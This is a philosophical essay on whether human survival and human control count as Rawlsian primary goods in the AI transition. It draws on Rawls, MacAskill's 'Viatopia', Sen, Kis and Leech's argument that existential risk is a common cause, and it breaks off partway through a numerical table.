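# Human survival and human control as goods that almost any values require

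## The claim and the ideas behind it

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, some writers argue that two things are worth protecting on almost any view of what matters. One is human survival, the continued existence of humanity. The other is human control, people's effective ability to steer what happens to them and their societies and to correct mistakes. The argument takes its form from the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), who held that certain goods are useful to people whatever else they want and called them primary goods. If survival and control are goods of this sort, people who will never agree about religion, economics or ethics could still agree to protect both as AI systems become more capable than humans.

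A monk wants a life of prayer and hopes that the order will outlast its present members. A socialist wants workers to own the firms they work in, and an entrepreneur wants to found firms and keep the profits. They have different conceptions of the good, a phrase philosophers use for a person's or group's view of what makes a life or a world worth having, and no argument is likely to reconcile them. But a monastery needs monks, a cooperative needs workers, and a company needs staff and customers. These people must also be able to act, whether by taking vows, voting out a manager or signing a contract. All three projects would end in a world without people, and if people existed but decided nothing, the projects would continue only as long as whoever did decide let them. The argument's main political attraction is that all three people can accept this without giving up any of their beliefs.

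### Rawls's original position and primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) sought principles for the "basic structure" of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social institutions, which assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. He proposed that the right principles are those that free and rational people would agree to from a fair starting point. This starting point, which he called the original position, is a thought experiment.

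Its fairness comes from a "veil of ignorance". Behind the veil the parties do not know their class, talents or attitude to risk, how rich their society is, how it governs itself, or which generation they belong to. They do know the general facts of economics, politics and psychology. Since nobody can tell which principles would favour them, nobody has a reason to hold out for special terms, and an argument that convinces one party will convince the rest.

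The veil also hides each party's conception of the good, and people who do not know what they want cannot easily say which principles would serve them best. Rawls says in his preface that he developed the notion of primary goods while trying to answer objections the philosopher Allan Gibbard had raised to an early draft of 1964–65. He answered that the parties can assume they would prefer more of certain goods to less, because these goods are normally useful whatever a person's plan of life. The parties can then rank principles by the share of these goods each principle would secure for them, without knowing what they will use the goods for.

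Rawls lists two kinds of primary goods. The social primary goods, which institutions distribute directly, are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the bases of self-respect. The natural primary goods, which institutions influence but do not distribute, include health and vigour, intelligence and imagination. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out in *Rawls' Theory of Justice* (1973) that a good can qualify as primary either because it has a central place in any conception of the good, as self-respect does, or because people need it as a means to most other things, as they need income and liberty. The argument about survival and control relies mainly on their usefulness as means. The entrepreneur can need humanity to survive for business reasons without giving it any special place among the things worth caring about.

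Rawls compares people's situations by their shares of the social goods. He doubted that people could agree on how to measure one another's happiness, but thought they could agree to use things they all want more of. He then argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible. The second allows inequalities of income and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged and attach to positions open to all. The liberties have lexical priority, meaning that no amount of extra income can make up for even a small loss of basic liberty. Rawls argues for this ranking separately. Showing that something is a primary good does not by itself establish how much weight it should have against the others, and the same will be true of survival and control.

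Rawls anticipated something like the monk's case. He conceded that once the veil lifts, some people may not want more of these goods, for religious or other reasons. He replied that nobody has to accept a larger share, and that having more liberty does a person no harm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, critics described ways of life for which one or another of the goods is useless, and Rawls came to defend the list on different grounds, drawn from Kant's picture of persons as reasonable and rational. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes a later definition of primary goods as "all-purpose means" for advancing any conception of the good that justice permits. Whether even that list is neutral between ways of life is still disputed.

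Neither human survival nor human control appears on Rawls's lists, because he was asking how the members of one continuing society should divide what they produce together, and he took the existence of that society for granted. For simplicity, he treated it as a closed system, isolated from other societies. He pictured the parties as something like heads of families, whose goodwill extends across at least two generations, and he wanted principles that could serve as a public charter in perpetuity. He discussed at length how much each generation should save for the next, but he assumed that there would be a next generation.

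Rawls also assumes that questions of justice arise among individuals whose capacities are similar enough that no one of them can dominate the rest. An AI system far more capable than any human would not fit that description. The "powers" on his list do not cover human control either, because he means the authority attached to particular offices within a society, not the ability of the society as a whole to determine its future.

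Rawls comes closest to discussing survival when he writes about the "common interest". He says that public order, public health and safety, and defence in a just war are conditions that let everyone pursue their aims, and that in an otherwise just society we can set aside the question of who benefits more. Humanity's survival looks more like public safety than like income, because nobody can have a larger share of it than anyone else. This also weakens Rawls's reply to the monk. A person who has no use for money can turn it down without affecting other people's money, but nobody can turn down an individual share of humanity's survival.

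### From persons to societies: MacAskill's "Viatopia"

The clearest attempt to apply Rawls's idea to the AI transition is *Viatopia*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill that Forethought published on 7 January 2026. Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies how to navigate the arrival of superintelligence, which MacAskill defines as AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. He complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described what a good society would look like afterward.

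MacAskill does not want to fill the gap with a utopia, since past utopias have tended to look appalling to later generations. He also rejects fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism" and Karl Popper had earlier called piecemeal engineering. He argues that this approach offers no way to choose among many huge problems that arrive at once. He proposes aiming instead for a good waystation, as travellers lost in the wilderness might climb to higher ground before they know where they should end up. This waystation is a "viatopia", a society on track for a near-best future even though its members do not yet know what such a future contains.

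To say what would put a society there, MacAskill turns to Rawls. Societal primary goods, by analogy with the personal kind, are things that benefit a society whatever futures its people are aiming towards. He suggests five:

- material abundance;
- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to coordinate, so as to avoid war and other competition that leaves everyone worse off;
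- the ability to reap gains from trade;
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

A separate list covers conditions that help a society steer towards the best outcomes and away from dystopias. The first is keeping many futures possible. The others are people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, deliberation in which better arguments win over time, decision procedures that help people achieve what they value, and enough stability that these arrangements aren't easily overturned. MacAskill calls all of this provisional.

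Rawls's goods belong to individuals, and his main question is who gets how much, whereas MacAskill's belong to a society as a whole. A society can be rich, inventive and safe while most of its members have little say in what it does. A good can therefore be useful to a society without giving the monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur each a reason to want it. An argument that they all have such a reason has to show that the good serves their aims too.

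The first list includes survival under catastrophic risk, which also covers disasters that many people would live through. How strictly MacAskill's framework requires survival depends on how viatopia is defined. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, a newsletter edition of the essay with its footnotes, defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today.

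If the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a society with an even chance of either has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which just qualifies it as a viatopia. A society with only a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but otherwise bound for a mediocre future worth 40, has an expected value of 0.9 × 40 = 36 and does not qualify. A low risk of extinction is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient on this definition. For people who reject numerical measures of value, MacAskill offers a variant under which a viatopia is very likely to lead to a near-best outcome and very unlikely to lead to an astronomically bad one, which rules out the society with an even chance of extinction.

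Human control is on neither list. Parts of the second list come close, since they describe people reflecting, deliberating and deciding, but MacAskill does not say that humans must keep the final say. He left the matter open again in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. Asked what distinguishes a viatopian state, MacAskill answered largely with questions, including how widely power is spread and whether only humans hold it or AIs and future generations also have influence. He said he strongly favours spreading power widely because any single ruler probably has the wrong moral outlook. This is a reason to have many decision-makers but does not show that all of them should be human, so anyone who wants to add human control to the societal primary goods needs a further argument.

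In the same interview, Wiblin asked whether the idea was slightly vacuous, since it seems only to recommend an intermediate position from which good things are likely. MacAskill accepted that it is a framework for organising thought and not a substantive theory, but said it still changes what one would recommend. People who tackle evils one by one might speed up AI development to cure diseases sooner. From a viatopian standpoint, avoiding lock-in to a very bad future matters more, even if the cures come later. (Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that later people can no longer change.) The example also shows how protecting survival or control might harm some people, including those waiting for the cures.

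### Means and ends, extinction and disempowerment

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the standard contrast between the final value of ends, which people value for their own sakes, and the instrumental value of means, which people value for the ends they promote. A thing can have both kinds of value, as health does for most people. In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), Christine Korsgaard warns against confusing this contrast with the one between intrinsic goods, whose value lies in themselves, and extrinsic goods, whose value comes from their relation to something else. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) reports that Korsgaard and several other philosophers think some things have final value that is not intrinsic. A widow may treasure a wedding ring for its own sake and because of whose it was. People might likewise care about humanity for its own sake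 and because it is theirs.

The argument from primary goods claims only that human survival and human control have instrumental value for almost everyone, so people who see nothing precious in the human species as such can accept it. But instrumental value depends on the facts. If some aim could succeed just as well without humans, or with humans who decide nothing, a person who held only that aim would have no instrumental reason to protect either good.

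Extinction would end human control, but humans could also lose control and survive, which is called disempowerment. People might live long and comfortable lives under AI systems that ran the economy, the courts and the armed forces, with no means of overruling them. Disempowerment comes in degrees, since a population could still run its schools after losing any say over its defence, and some forms would be easier to reverse than others. It can also happen with a human in charge. A dictator who ruled through obedient AI would have plenty of control, but the monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur would have almost none. Control is useful to each of them only if they have some share in it, so Rawls's question about distribution applies to control in a way that it does not to survival.

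Researchers who study the worst outcomes of new technologies usually want a term that covers more than extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that defining the term by human extinction leaves out outcomes that would be similarly bad and that worry analysts at least as much. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), includes both the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Whether permanent disempowerment would destroy that potential depends on what one thinks a desirable future requires. Under Bostrom's wording, a future in which humans die out and AI systems flourish might not count as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life that began on Earth would still exist. *Two Types of AI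 Existential Risk* deliberately uses "humanity" instead. In the sense used in the argument from primary goods, human survival would be lost in such a future, however well the AI systems fared.

How much the argument can support depends on three questions. Are survival and control all-purpose goods, or do some serious aims need neither? Where does the argument fail, given that a species is not a person, humanity might survive into a permanently bad future, and AI systems might conceivably govern well? If the argument succeeds, what priority should survival and control have when protecting them conflicts with other things people value, including their liberty?

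## Whether Rawls's primary goods are neutral between ways of life

The parties in Rawls's original position compare principles by the primary goods each would secure. This is fair only if those goods do not favour some ways of life over others. Kis (2002) explains in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that this requires nobody in ordinary life to have an aim that both conflicts with having more of the primary goods and outweighs the desire for them. If somebody has such an aim, the party representing them may harm them by securing a larger share. Presenting human survival and human control as common ground involves a similar assumption about people as different as a monk, a socialist and an entrepreneur.

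### The charge of individualism

Thomas Nagel's "Rawls on Justice" and Adina Schwartz's "Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods", both published in 1973, argue that Rawls's list of primary goods is not neutral. Adrian Piper summarises both objections in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*. Schwartz argued that parties who prefer more primary goods to fewer will help create a society based on the preference for more wealth, and that a party who turned out to be a socialist could not accept such a society. Nagel argued that the concept of primary goods is itself biased towards individualism and against conceptions of the good that depend on relationships among people. The parties may therefore discover, once the veil of ignorance lifts, that they have committed themselves to institutions that violate their deepest convictions.

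An entrepreneur can use a larger income alone, but someone who wants to live among neighbours who own the land together needs neighbours who want the same, and extra income does not supply them. Kis compares two societies that both respect basic rights. One runs on private property, markets and associations that people join and leave as they please. In the other, people have overlapping claims to the same resources, owe open-ended help to kin and neighbours, and belong for life to the communities of their birth. Rawls holds that people draw self-respect from equal rights and from associations they freely form. A defender of the communal society could answer that the right kind of self-respect comes from belonging and tradition. Kis stresses that this disagreement is ethical, so psychologists could not settle it by finding out where people feel more secure.

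Critics of this kind can accept that money is useful to everyone, but they deny that it is equally useful to everyone or that everyone wants more of it. Suppose a country's average income doubles. The entrepreneur opens new branches, while the monastery repairs its roof and then has little use for the rest. Both have benefited, but a country organised around raising incomes will suit the entrepreneur much better. The socialist might find plenty of uses for the money and still not want to live in such a country.

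The argument about survival and control can rest on a weaker claim than Rawls needed. He used primary goods to compare people's shares, and the comparison looks unfair if the same share does far more for some people than for others. But the monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur each have a reason to protect something if each needs it for some purpose. Unequal usefulness becomes a problem when protection requires sacrifices, because the people who gain least from it have the least reason to make them.

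Some philosophers have tried to show that the original list is neutral. Kis discusses a 1975 article in which Allen Buchanan argued that a rational person admits that any conception of the good might be mistaken, and so wants the freedom to examine their own and enough resources to act on a better one. Kis replies with the case of an ascetic who believes that, in a world with so much misery, the only life worth living is one of hard work and giving away everything beyond bare subsistence. The ascetic can admit that they might become a hedonist in old age. But saving money for that possibility would go against their present convictions, so advising them to save out of prudence would not be neutral between the two ways of life.

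Will Kymlicka offered another defence in 1989. He argued that how hard a way of life is to sustain depends partly on how many other people freely choose it, so socialists who cannot persuade enough people to join them have no complaint about unfair treatment. Rawls had argued similarly in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), where he questioned whether we should regret the passing of a way of life that cannot keep its adherents under equal freedom and toleration. Kis answers that a way of life can collapse without anyone rejecting it. For example, farmers might share their surpluses with neighbours in need. In a good year, many of them sell part of their surplus instead, each expecting the others to go on sharing. In the next bad year there is little left to share, so people in need have to borrow on the market and the old system ends.

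The farmers in this story may have had all the liberty and income they could use, but they had no way to decide together whether to keep their system. Kis imagines communalists who would write limits on ownership into the constitution to protect people from their own willingness to free-ride. He thinks they are wrong about which society is better, but their proposal suggests that a communal way of life can have more use for collective control than an individualist one. Human control includes people's ability to steer their societies, so the charge of individualism has less force against it than against income. People may still want different kinds of control. The entrepreneur wants to run the firm without interference, while the socialist wants the workers to be able to interfere.

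This objection applies even less to human survival, which is a precondition of all these ways of life and not a resource that some of them can use better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* makes a related point about individuals. In reply to critics who think nobody can choose principles rationally without knowing their own final ends, it argues that people know, whatever their ends, that personal security and the absence of social chaos are conditions of almost anyone's good life. Even so, some plans depend on humanity's survival more than others. Someone founding a religious order meant to last a thousand years depends on it far more than someone planning next summer's holiday.

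### What people can do with what they have

Nagel and Schwartz were concerned with people who want different things. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that people who want the same things and have the same goods may still be unequally placed. He gives the example of a disabled person who gets less out of a given income than others do. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, and it measures advantage by primary goods, so it gives this person neither more nor less because of the disability. Utilitarianism may give them less, if an extra pound would produce more happiness for someone else. A theory that equalised happiness would help an unhappy disabled person but do little for one with a cheerful temperament.

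Sen thinks this problem extends beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size. He accuses Rawls of an element of "fetishism" for treating advantage as a matter of the goods themselves rather than a relationship between goods and persons. Sen would instead look at basic capabilities, such as a person's ability to move about, get enough to eat, find clothing and shelter, and take part in the life of the community.

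The objection applies directly to human control. Suppose an AI system decides who receives loans and welfare payments, and the law gives everyone the same right to appeal to a human official. A person with free time, a good education and a lawyer may get a bad decision reversed, while a person with two jobs who cannot follow the system's reasoning probably will not. The second person has much less control despite having the same right. If control means people's *effective* ability to steer events, the definition already includes Sen's correction, because a right that people cannot use adds nothing to their control. However, control in this sense is harder to measure than legal rights.

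Piper reports a related criticism by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people cannot own rights and liberties the way they own income or property, because rights regulate how people deal with one another and people enjoy them only by exercising them. A public that kept a formal veto over AI systems but lacked the knowledge to use it would have a right it could not exercise.

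Control resembles wealth in other ways. People can have more or less of it, one person's gain is often another's loss, and some people can do more with a given amount than others. Human survival isn't divided among people and has none of these features.

### Ranking bundles of goods

Rawls's second principle requires him to identify the least advantaged. To do that, he must decide who is better off when, for example, one person earns more and another has more authority at work. The difficulty of weighing several primary goods against one another is known as the index problem.

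Rawls considerably narrows the problem of weighting primary goods in an index. Basic liberties have lexical priority over everything else on the list, and fair equality of opportunity has priority over the difference principle, so neither needs a weight. This leaves income and wealth, the powers attached to offices, and the social bases of self-respect. Kis explains that Rawls simplifies the problem further by counting only the position of the worst-off group, in which low income and lack of authority usually go together. But identifying that group first requires comparing it with the others. Kis adds that when Rawls discusses the index, he says almost nothing about self-respect, which elsewhere he calls perhaps the most important primary good.

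Rawls returns to the subject in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He sets the general problem aside and uses income and wealth alone as a simple example. He concedes that this version presumably cannot decide between a democracy with private property and democratic socialism, because that choice depends on how much weight authority and self-respect should have. The simplified index therefore does not resolve the main issue that divides the socialist from the entrepreneur.

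Sen admits that his own proposal, which replaces goods with capabilities, has a comparable index problem. He expects people's broadly similar preferences to settle some comparisons and thinks social conventions would have to settle the rest, so the answers would vary between cultures. The problem would disappear if there were only one primary good, such as Bruce Ackerman's imaginary "manna", a substance that can turn into any object a person desires. Kis objects that real people hold mixtures of goods that do not convert freely into one another. He adds that parties who cared only about getting as much manna as possible would have no reason to give liberty priority.

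Control has its own index problem. If a town gains a say over its schools but loses its say over policing, people who care about different things will disagree about whether it has more control or less. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has similarly found that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing the agent's final goals.

Humanity either survives or does not, but policies can raise or lower the probability that it survives. Suppose one policy leaves a 2 per cent risk of extinction and keeps the main decisions about AI with elected governments. Another reduces the risk to 1 per cent by handing those decisions to a small international authority. The monk, the socialist and the entrepreneur could agree that lower risk and more control are both good, and still disagree about which policy is better.

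### Rawls's revision and what it costs

In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls describes his original account of primary goods as a serious weakness. He had left it unclear whether a good counts as primary only because of facts about human psychology or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He now takes the second view. In this ideal, people have two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and honour fair terms of cooperation, and the other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Primary goods are what people need to develop and use these powers as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a complete life.

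"Social Unity and Primary Goods" applies this to each of the primary goods. Freedom of thought and conscience allows people to examine their conception of the good, and freedom of movement and occupation allows them to act on a change of mind. Offices and positions of responsibility let people use their capacities for self-government. Income and wealth are means to many different ends, and the social bases of self-respect let people pursue their aims with confidence. Rawls denies that one could draw up the list by surveying what people want and working out what they need to get it. He says there may be few ends, if any, that people generally share.

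The revision gives Rawls an answer to the charge of bias. Primary goods now need only support a sufficiently wide range of worthwhile lives that are compatible with justice. They don't have to serve every aim, or serve all aims equally well. Rawls sees no need, for example, to help people who want to oppress others for its own sake. He also holds citizens responsible for their preferences. Someone who is miserable without expensive wines has no claim to a larger income than someone who is content with milk, bread and beans, since people with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to what they could expect to afford.

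Rawls concedes much more to Sen. In the essay, he assumes that everyone's physical and mental capacities fall within a normal range, and he sets aside special medical needs. He suggests that Sen's basic capabilities may be an essential complement to primary goods in such cases. He adds that if his approach cannot handle the ordinary health needs of cooperating citizens, he may have to abandon the idea of primary goods.

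The revision strengthens the case for human control. If AI systems made every major decision, people could still form and revise their views about how to live, but they could no longer settle fair terms of cooperation among themselves, which is one use of their sense of justice. The revision also supports sharing control widely, because free and equal citizens each have a claim to some part in governing. That claim rules out a dictator who commands obedient AI. The usefulness of control is not enough to rule this out, since control is useful to dictators too.

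But this defence works only for people who accept the ideal of free and equal citizens, and many do not. Kis describes an old-fashioned conservative who thinks that too much public scrutiny would destroy a valuable tradition. This person can admit to being fallible and still favour censorship and reserve freedom of thought for the wise. Such a conservative might strongly prefer human rule to AI rule but see no reason to give everyone a share in ruling.

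According to Kis, Rawls's later work accepts a limit of this kind. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls addresses citizens of constitutional democracies and expects life under democratic institutions to bring their religious and ethical views gradually into line with democratic principles. Kis considers this limit "too high a price", because a theory that starts from the shared convictions of democratic citizens cannot show that constitutional democracy is better than its rivals. The limit is more serious for advanced AI, because decisions about it affect people under many kinds of government, including some whose rulers reject the democratic ideal. An agreement with those rulers would need some other basis.

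People's plans depend on survival whatever they think about free and equal citizenship, so the case for survival does not need to appeal to that ideal. A defender of human control has to choose between a broad claim and a liberal one. The broad claim is that people with very different aims have reason to want *some* humans to be able to steer events and correct mistakes. The liberal claim is that every person should have a share in doing so. A cleric who believes that only the devout should govern can accept the broad claim but will reject the liberal one, because it gives a share of control to everyone else too.

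## The argument that almost every aim needs humanity to survive

A cleric who wants rule by the devout and a liberal who wants rule by everyone would both have nobody to rule in an empty world. Gavin Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, turns this thought into an argument that can start from almost any value. Leech imagines someone who thinks art is the only thing that makes life worth living. This person might spend their days in galleries, go into finance to fund artists, or campaign for public spending on the arts. But they might also look into the ways the world could end, since nobody can enjoy art once everyone is dead. The argument has three steps:

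1. Aesthetic experience is good in itself.
2. The extinction of life would destroy all aesthetic experience and prevent any in the future.
3. So reducing the risk of extinction is good, if only to protect the conditions for aesthetic experience.

Other values can replace art in the first step of the argument, and the conclusion stays the same. Leech borrows a list of well over a hundred candidates from Caspar Oesterheld. It includes asceticism and religion for the monk, collective property for the socialist, and wealth and competition for the entrepreneur.

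### Earlier versions

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes says that without a government strong enough to keep the peace, there is no farming, building, shipping, art or learning, because nobody can count on keeping the results of their work. A farmer and a poet want different things, but both have reason to seek peace, which Hobbes makes the first law of nature. However, he is concerned with each person's own life, not the survival of the species. He also has more than bare survival in mind, since he says people give up their unlimited freedom to secure both their lives and the means of living without growing weary of life.

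In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also starts from survival. Older theories of natural law held that nature sets a proper end for human beings, which reason can discover. This end included cultivating the intellect for Aristotle and knowing God for Aquinas, and survival was only its lowest part. People dispute the higher parts, so Hart keeps only survival. He treats most people's wish to go on living, even in misery, as a plain fact that could have been otherwise. From this wish and a few truisms about human nature, he derives rules that any lasting society must have, which he calls the minimum content of natural law. For example, people can easily injure one another, so every society needs to restrict violence.

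Hart does not think he has to defend the wish to survive, because anyone who asks how people should live together already assumes that they aim to live. He says he is concerned with arrangements for continued existence, "not with those of a suicide club". This is a fair assumption in a theory of law, but it cannot settle an argument about extinction, where people may disagree about whether there should be later generations. A couple who decide against children because they expect the future to be cruel can still want to live, and obey the law, until they die of old age.

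Doyal and Gough (1991), in *A theory of human need*, come closer to pairing survival with control. They argue that all people, whatever their culture, have objective needs for health and autonomy. Gough (2003) summarises the reasoning in *Lists and thresholds*. Serious harm is whatever fundamentally disables people from pursuing their own vision of the good. Nobody can pursue any vision without a living body and some ability to choose, so physical survival and personal autonomy are the most basic needs. Both are needs of individuals, and although Doyal and Gough also list four things a society must have to last (production, reproduction, cultural transmission and political authority), they treat these as preconditions for meeting individual needs.

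Doyal and Gough leave something off their list of more specific needs, which includes clean water and protective housing, if some people live healthy and autonomous lives without it. They exclude sexual relationships for this reason. By that standard, a single serious aim that could succeed after human extinction would keep human survival off a list of universal needs. Leech's argument, however, only requires survival to be useful for *almost* every aim.

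The most ambitious version of the argument concerns AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) proposes five values that AI systems should respect: survival, survival across generations, society, education and truth. These are values for groups, so the monk may stay celibate as long as enough other people have children. Hou and Green argue that nobody can coherently reject survival. Humans are the only organisms known to make moral judgements, so valuing human extinction means valuing "non-valuing", which they call a contradiction.

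But a person can value a world that contains nobody to value it, perhaps because it also contains nobody who suffers. That person may be badly mistaken, but they are not contradicting themselves. Similarly, a parliament's vote to dissolve itself is valid even though no parliament will be left to approve of the result.

The argument also assumes that humans will remain the only beings that make moral judgements. Hou and Green consider whether a conscious AI might supersede humans as a source of moral value, and reply that theirs is an ethic for the human species. This reply will satisfy people who already side with humanity, but it gives no reason to anyone else. Leech's argument is more modest and easier to defend, because it gives each person a reason based on something they already value.

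### Survival makes evils possible too

A commenter on Leech's post pointed out that the argument can also run in reverse. Suffering is bad in itself, and extinction would end human suffering and prevent any more, so extinction would be good, at least in that respect. The same reasoning works for cruelty and injustice, and Oesterheld's list already includes pain and racism. Leech replied that avoiding an evil is few people's primary value, whereas almost everyone values something on the list of goods. The commenter thought that even more people would name an evil, and that they would agree more about which things are evils. The question would then be how much weight to give the goods and the evils.

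The commenter is right that being necessary for something good does not make a thing good overall, since it may also be necessary for something bad, as oxygen is for both doctors and murderers. The instrumental value of survival depends on everything it makes possible. Suppose someone expects the human future to contain goods worth 100 and evils worth 70. Survival is then worth 30 to this person. If they came to expect evils worth 120, it would be worth minus 20. Leech's third step shows only that reducing the risk of extinction is good in one respect. For it to be good overall by the art lover's standards, they must also expect the future to contain more of what they value than of what they deplore.

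However, the reversed argument fails for some evils. Socialists want workers to be free from exploitation. Extinction would end exploitation, but it would leave no workers to be free, so socialists would gain nothing. Similarly, most people who oppose racism want people to treat one another as equals. Suffering is the harder case, because many people think less of it is better even if nobody is around to benefit.

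In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, the philosopher Theron Pummer argues that all minimally plausible moral views agree that it is very important to prevent a catastrophe that would wipe out intelligent life on Earth. He accepts that this agreement depends on what future lives will be like. He is optimistic that they will be very good, but in reply to comments he calls this a hunch, says he lacks the best evidence for it, and adds that wild animal suffering complicates the matter. People who are more pessimistic, or who think some futures would be worse than extinction, can accept the rest of the argument and still reject its conclusion.

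### Honouring a value and promoting it

Leech's argument also assumes that people who value something want there to be more of it, now and in the future. Philip Pettit, in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000), describes two ways of responding to a value. People promote a value when they act so that there will be more of it overall. They instantiate it, or "honour" it in Pettit's earlier terminology, when they act on it in their own conduct, even if this leads to less of it overall. A pacifist who instantiates peace refuses to use violence whatever happens, while one who promotes it wants as little violence in the world as possible and might fight a war that would end all wars. In practice the two will often agree. In Pettit's example, the Quakers and Bertrand Russell both opposed the First World War but disagreed about the Second.

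Extinction would prevent every future act of honesty, but it would not make anyone living today dishonest. Someone who honours honesty by telling the truth may therefore see no connection between that value and the risk of extinction. Leech accepts this and says that Kantians, Aristotelians and followers of some religions can avoid the argument's conclusion in this way.

Pettit thinks that people who only honour their values must accept a drawback to stay consistent. Suppose a Quaker judges that anyone in a certain situation ought to refrain from violence. The Quaker then seems to have a reason to want as many people as possible to refrain, and in unusual circumstances using violence might be the best way to bring that about. To avoid this conclusion, the Quaker has to say that the rightness of an action gives a reason only to the person who performs it. Pettit considers this drawback substantial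 but not absolutely prohibitive. A Quaker who accepts it can say that a longer human future would contain more non-violence and deny that this is a reason to protect that future.

Few people take such a strict view of everything they care about. Pummer argues that any plausible ethics of duty or virtue must give some weight to promoting good outcomes, and quotes Rawls's remark that a doctrine that ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy". Leech suspects that such theories are really rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their results. Pummer's view is more convincing, because a Quaker who refuses to kill for any purpose can still believe in pulling a drowning child out of a river without being a utilitarian.

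Pummer qualifies this claim. On these views, people have strong reasons to reduce the risk at least when they can do so without significantly harming others or damaging their own character. The Quaker might campaign for a treaty to ban a dangerous technology but refuse to support a war to enforce it, while someone who cares only about promoting non-violence might support both. So two people can agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about what anyone may do to prevent it.

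Doyal and Gough offer another argument from duty to survival. As Gough explains it, a group cannot consistently impose duties on its members without making sure they have what they need to carry them out. Members must be alive to do their duty, so this is a good argument for protecting people who already exist. It is a much weaker argument for ensuring that humanity has a future, because people who are never born have no duties and so don't need the means to carry them out.

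### Aims that do not need humans, or do not need them for long

The second step in Leech's argument is about the extinction of *life*, which is broader than human extinction. The difference doesn't matter to the entrepreneur, but it matters to a deep ecologist who values wild nature and thinks people do it more harm than good. Leech notes that such a person would have to hope for a "horrendously narrow" catastrophe that killed every human but spared other species. A commenter replied that nature also needs humans in the long run. In 500 million to a billion years, the brightening sun will make the Earth too hot for most plants and animals, and humans could shade the planet or carry species elsewhere. Leech doubted that this would persuade deep ecologists, who may prefer to let nature take its course.

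AI raises a similar question about art. If advanced AI systems outlived humanity and kept composing music, something of value would survive for a person who valued the music itself. If that person valued aesthetic experience, as in Leech's example, it would matter whether the systems experienced anything. Pummer says he is concerned with sentient life, particularly intelligent life, rather than humanity as such. On a view like that, the case for human survival depends partly on who or what would be left.

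One commenter on Leech's post suggested that Christians might worry somewhat less about extinction than atheists do, because they believe that God also acts in the world. The commenter did not think this made human planning pointless. But this belief might also lead the monk to see less need to secure a human future personally, even if the monk's order needs that future as much as the entrepreneur's company does.

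Other aims need people to survive for only a few decades. Someone who wants to finish a novel and see their children grow up has reason to prevent a catastrophe during those years, but it is much like their reason to avoid any other early death. Leech considered exempting people with person-affecting views, who think that outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, often only those alive now. He decided that they too would probably have to act if the chance of extinction in the next 80 years was high enough, perhaps 1 per cent. Under his post, one commenter cited a model in which reducing the risk cost about $100,000 for each present life saved, compared with about $3,500 for a malaria charity. Another cited an estimate of between $3 and $1,000 per life for work on AI risk. These estimates are too far apart to settle whether someone who counts only people alive today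 should fund work on extinction risk or the malaria charity.

Leech lists the views whose holders do not have to work on reducing the risk. Some people are far more than 99 per cent confident that nothing can affect it, or refuse to base moral decisions on probabilities. Egoists put themselves first, and "parochialists" put the people close to them ahead of any number of distant strangers. Nihilists deny that anything is morally good or bad, and people who only honour values need not create more of what they value. Antinatalists and absolute negative utilitarians think life is generally bad in itself, and others think that humans do more harm than good or that preventing futures full of suffering is more urgent. Satisficers hold that once there is enough of something good, adding more does not matter morally. Leech originally exempted people who were almost certain that extinction would not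 happen, but the philosopher Toby Ord convinced him that such people should expect a very long future, which makes protecting it more valuable. The list must cover a large part of the world's population, since many parents are parochialists. But even parochialists with no duty to work on the risk have a reason to care about it, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill their children.

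### From "good" to "most important"

Leech admits it is obvious that the end of the world would be bad from many points of view. The argument becomes interesting only if reducing the risk is the *most important* thing the art lover can do. He thinks this would follow if extinction were fairly likely fairly soon and people could do something about it. He finds it implausible that one lifetime spent promoting art directly could outweigh all the art of the future. But one person's efforts can change the probability of extinction only slightly, so the art lover should compare the direct work with a very small share of that future art, not all of it.

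An illustration with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an art lover could add 1 per cent to the world's art every year for 50 years. This would create 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 years' worth of art at the present rate. Alternatively, they could reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. If art would otherwise last for *T* years, this is worth *T* ÷ 1,000,000 years of art on average, which is more than half a year only if *T* is greater than 500,000. The answer changes with the size of the reduction:

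| Reduction in the risk of extinction | How long art must otherwise last for this to beat direct work |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 500 years |
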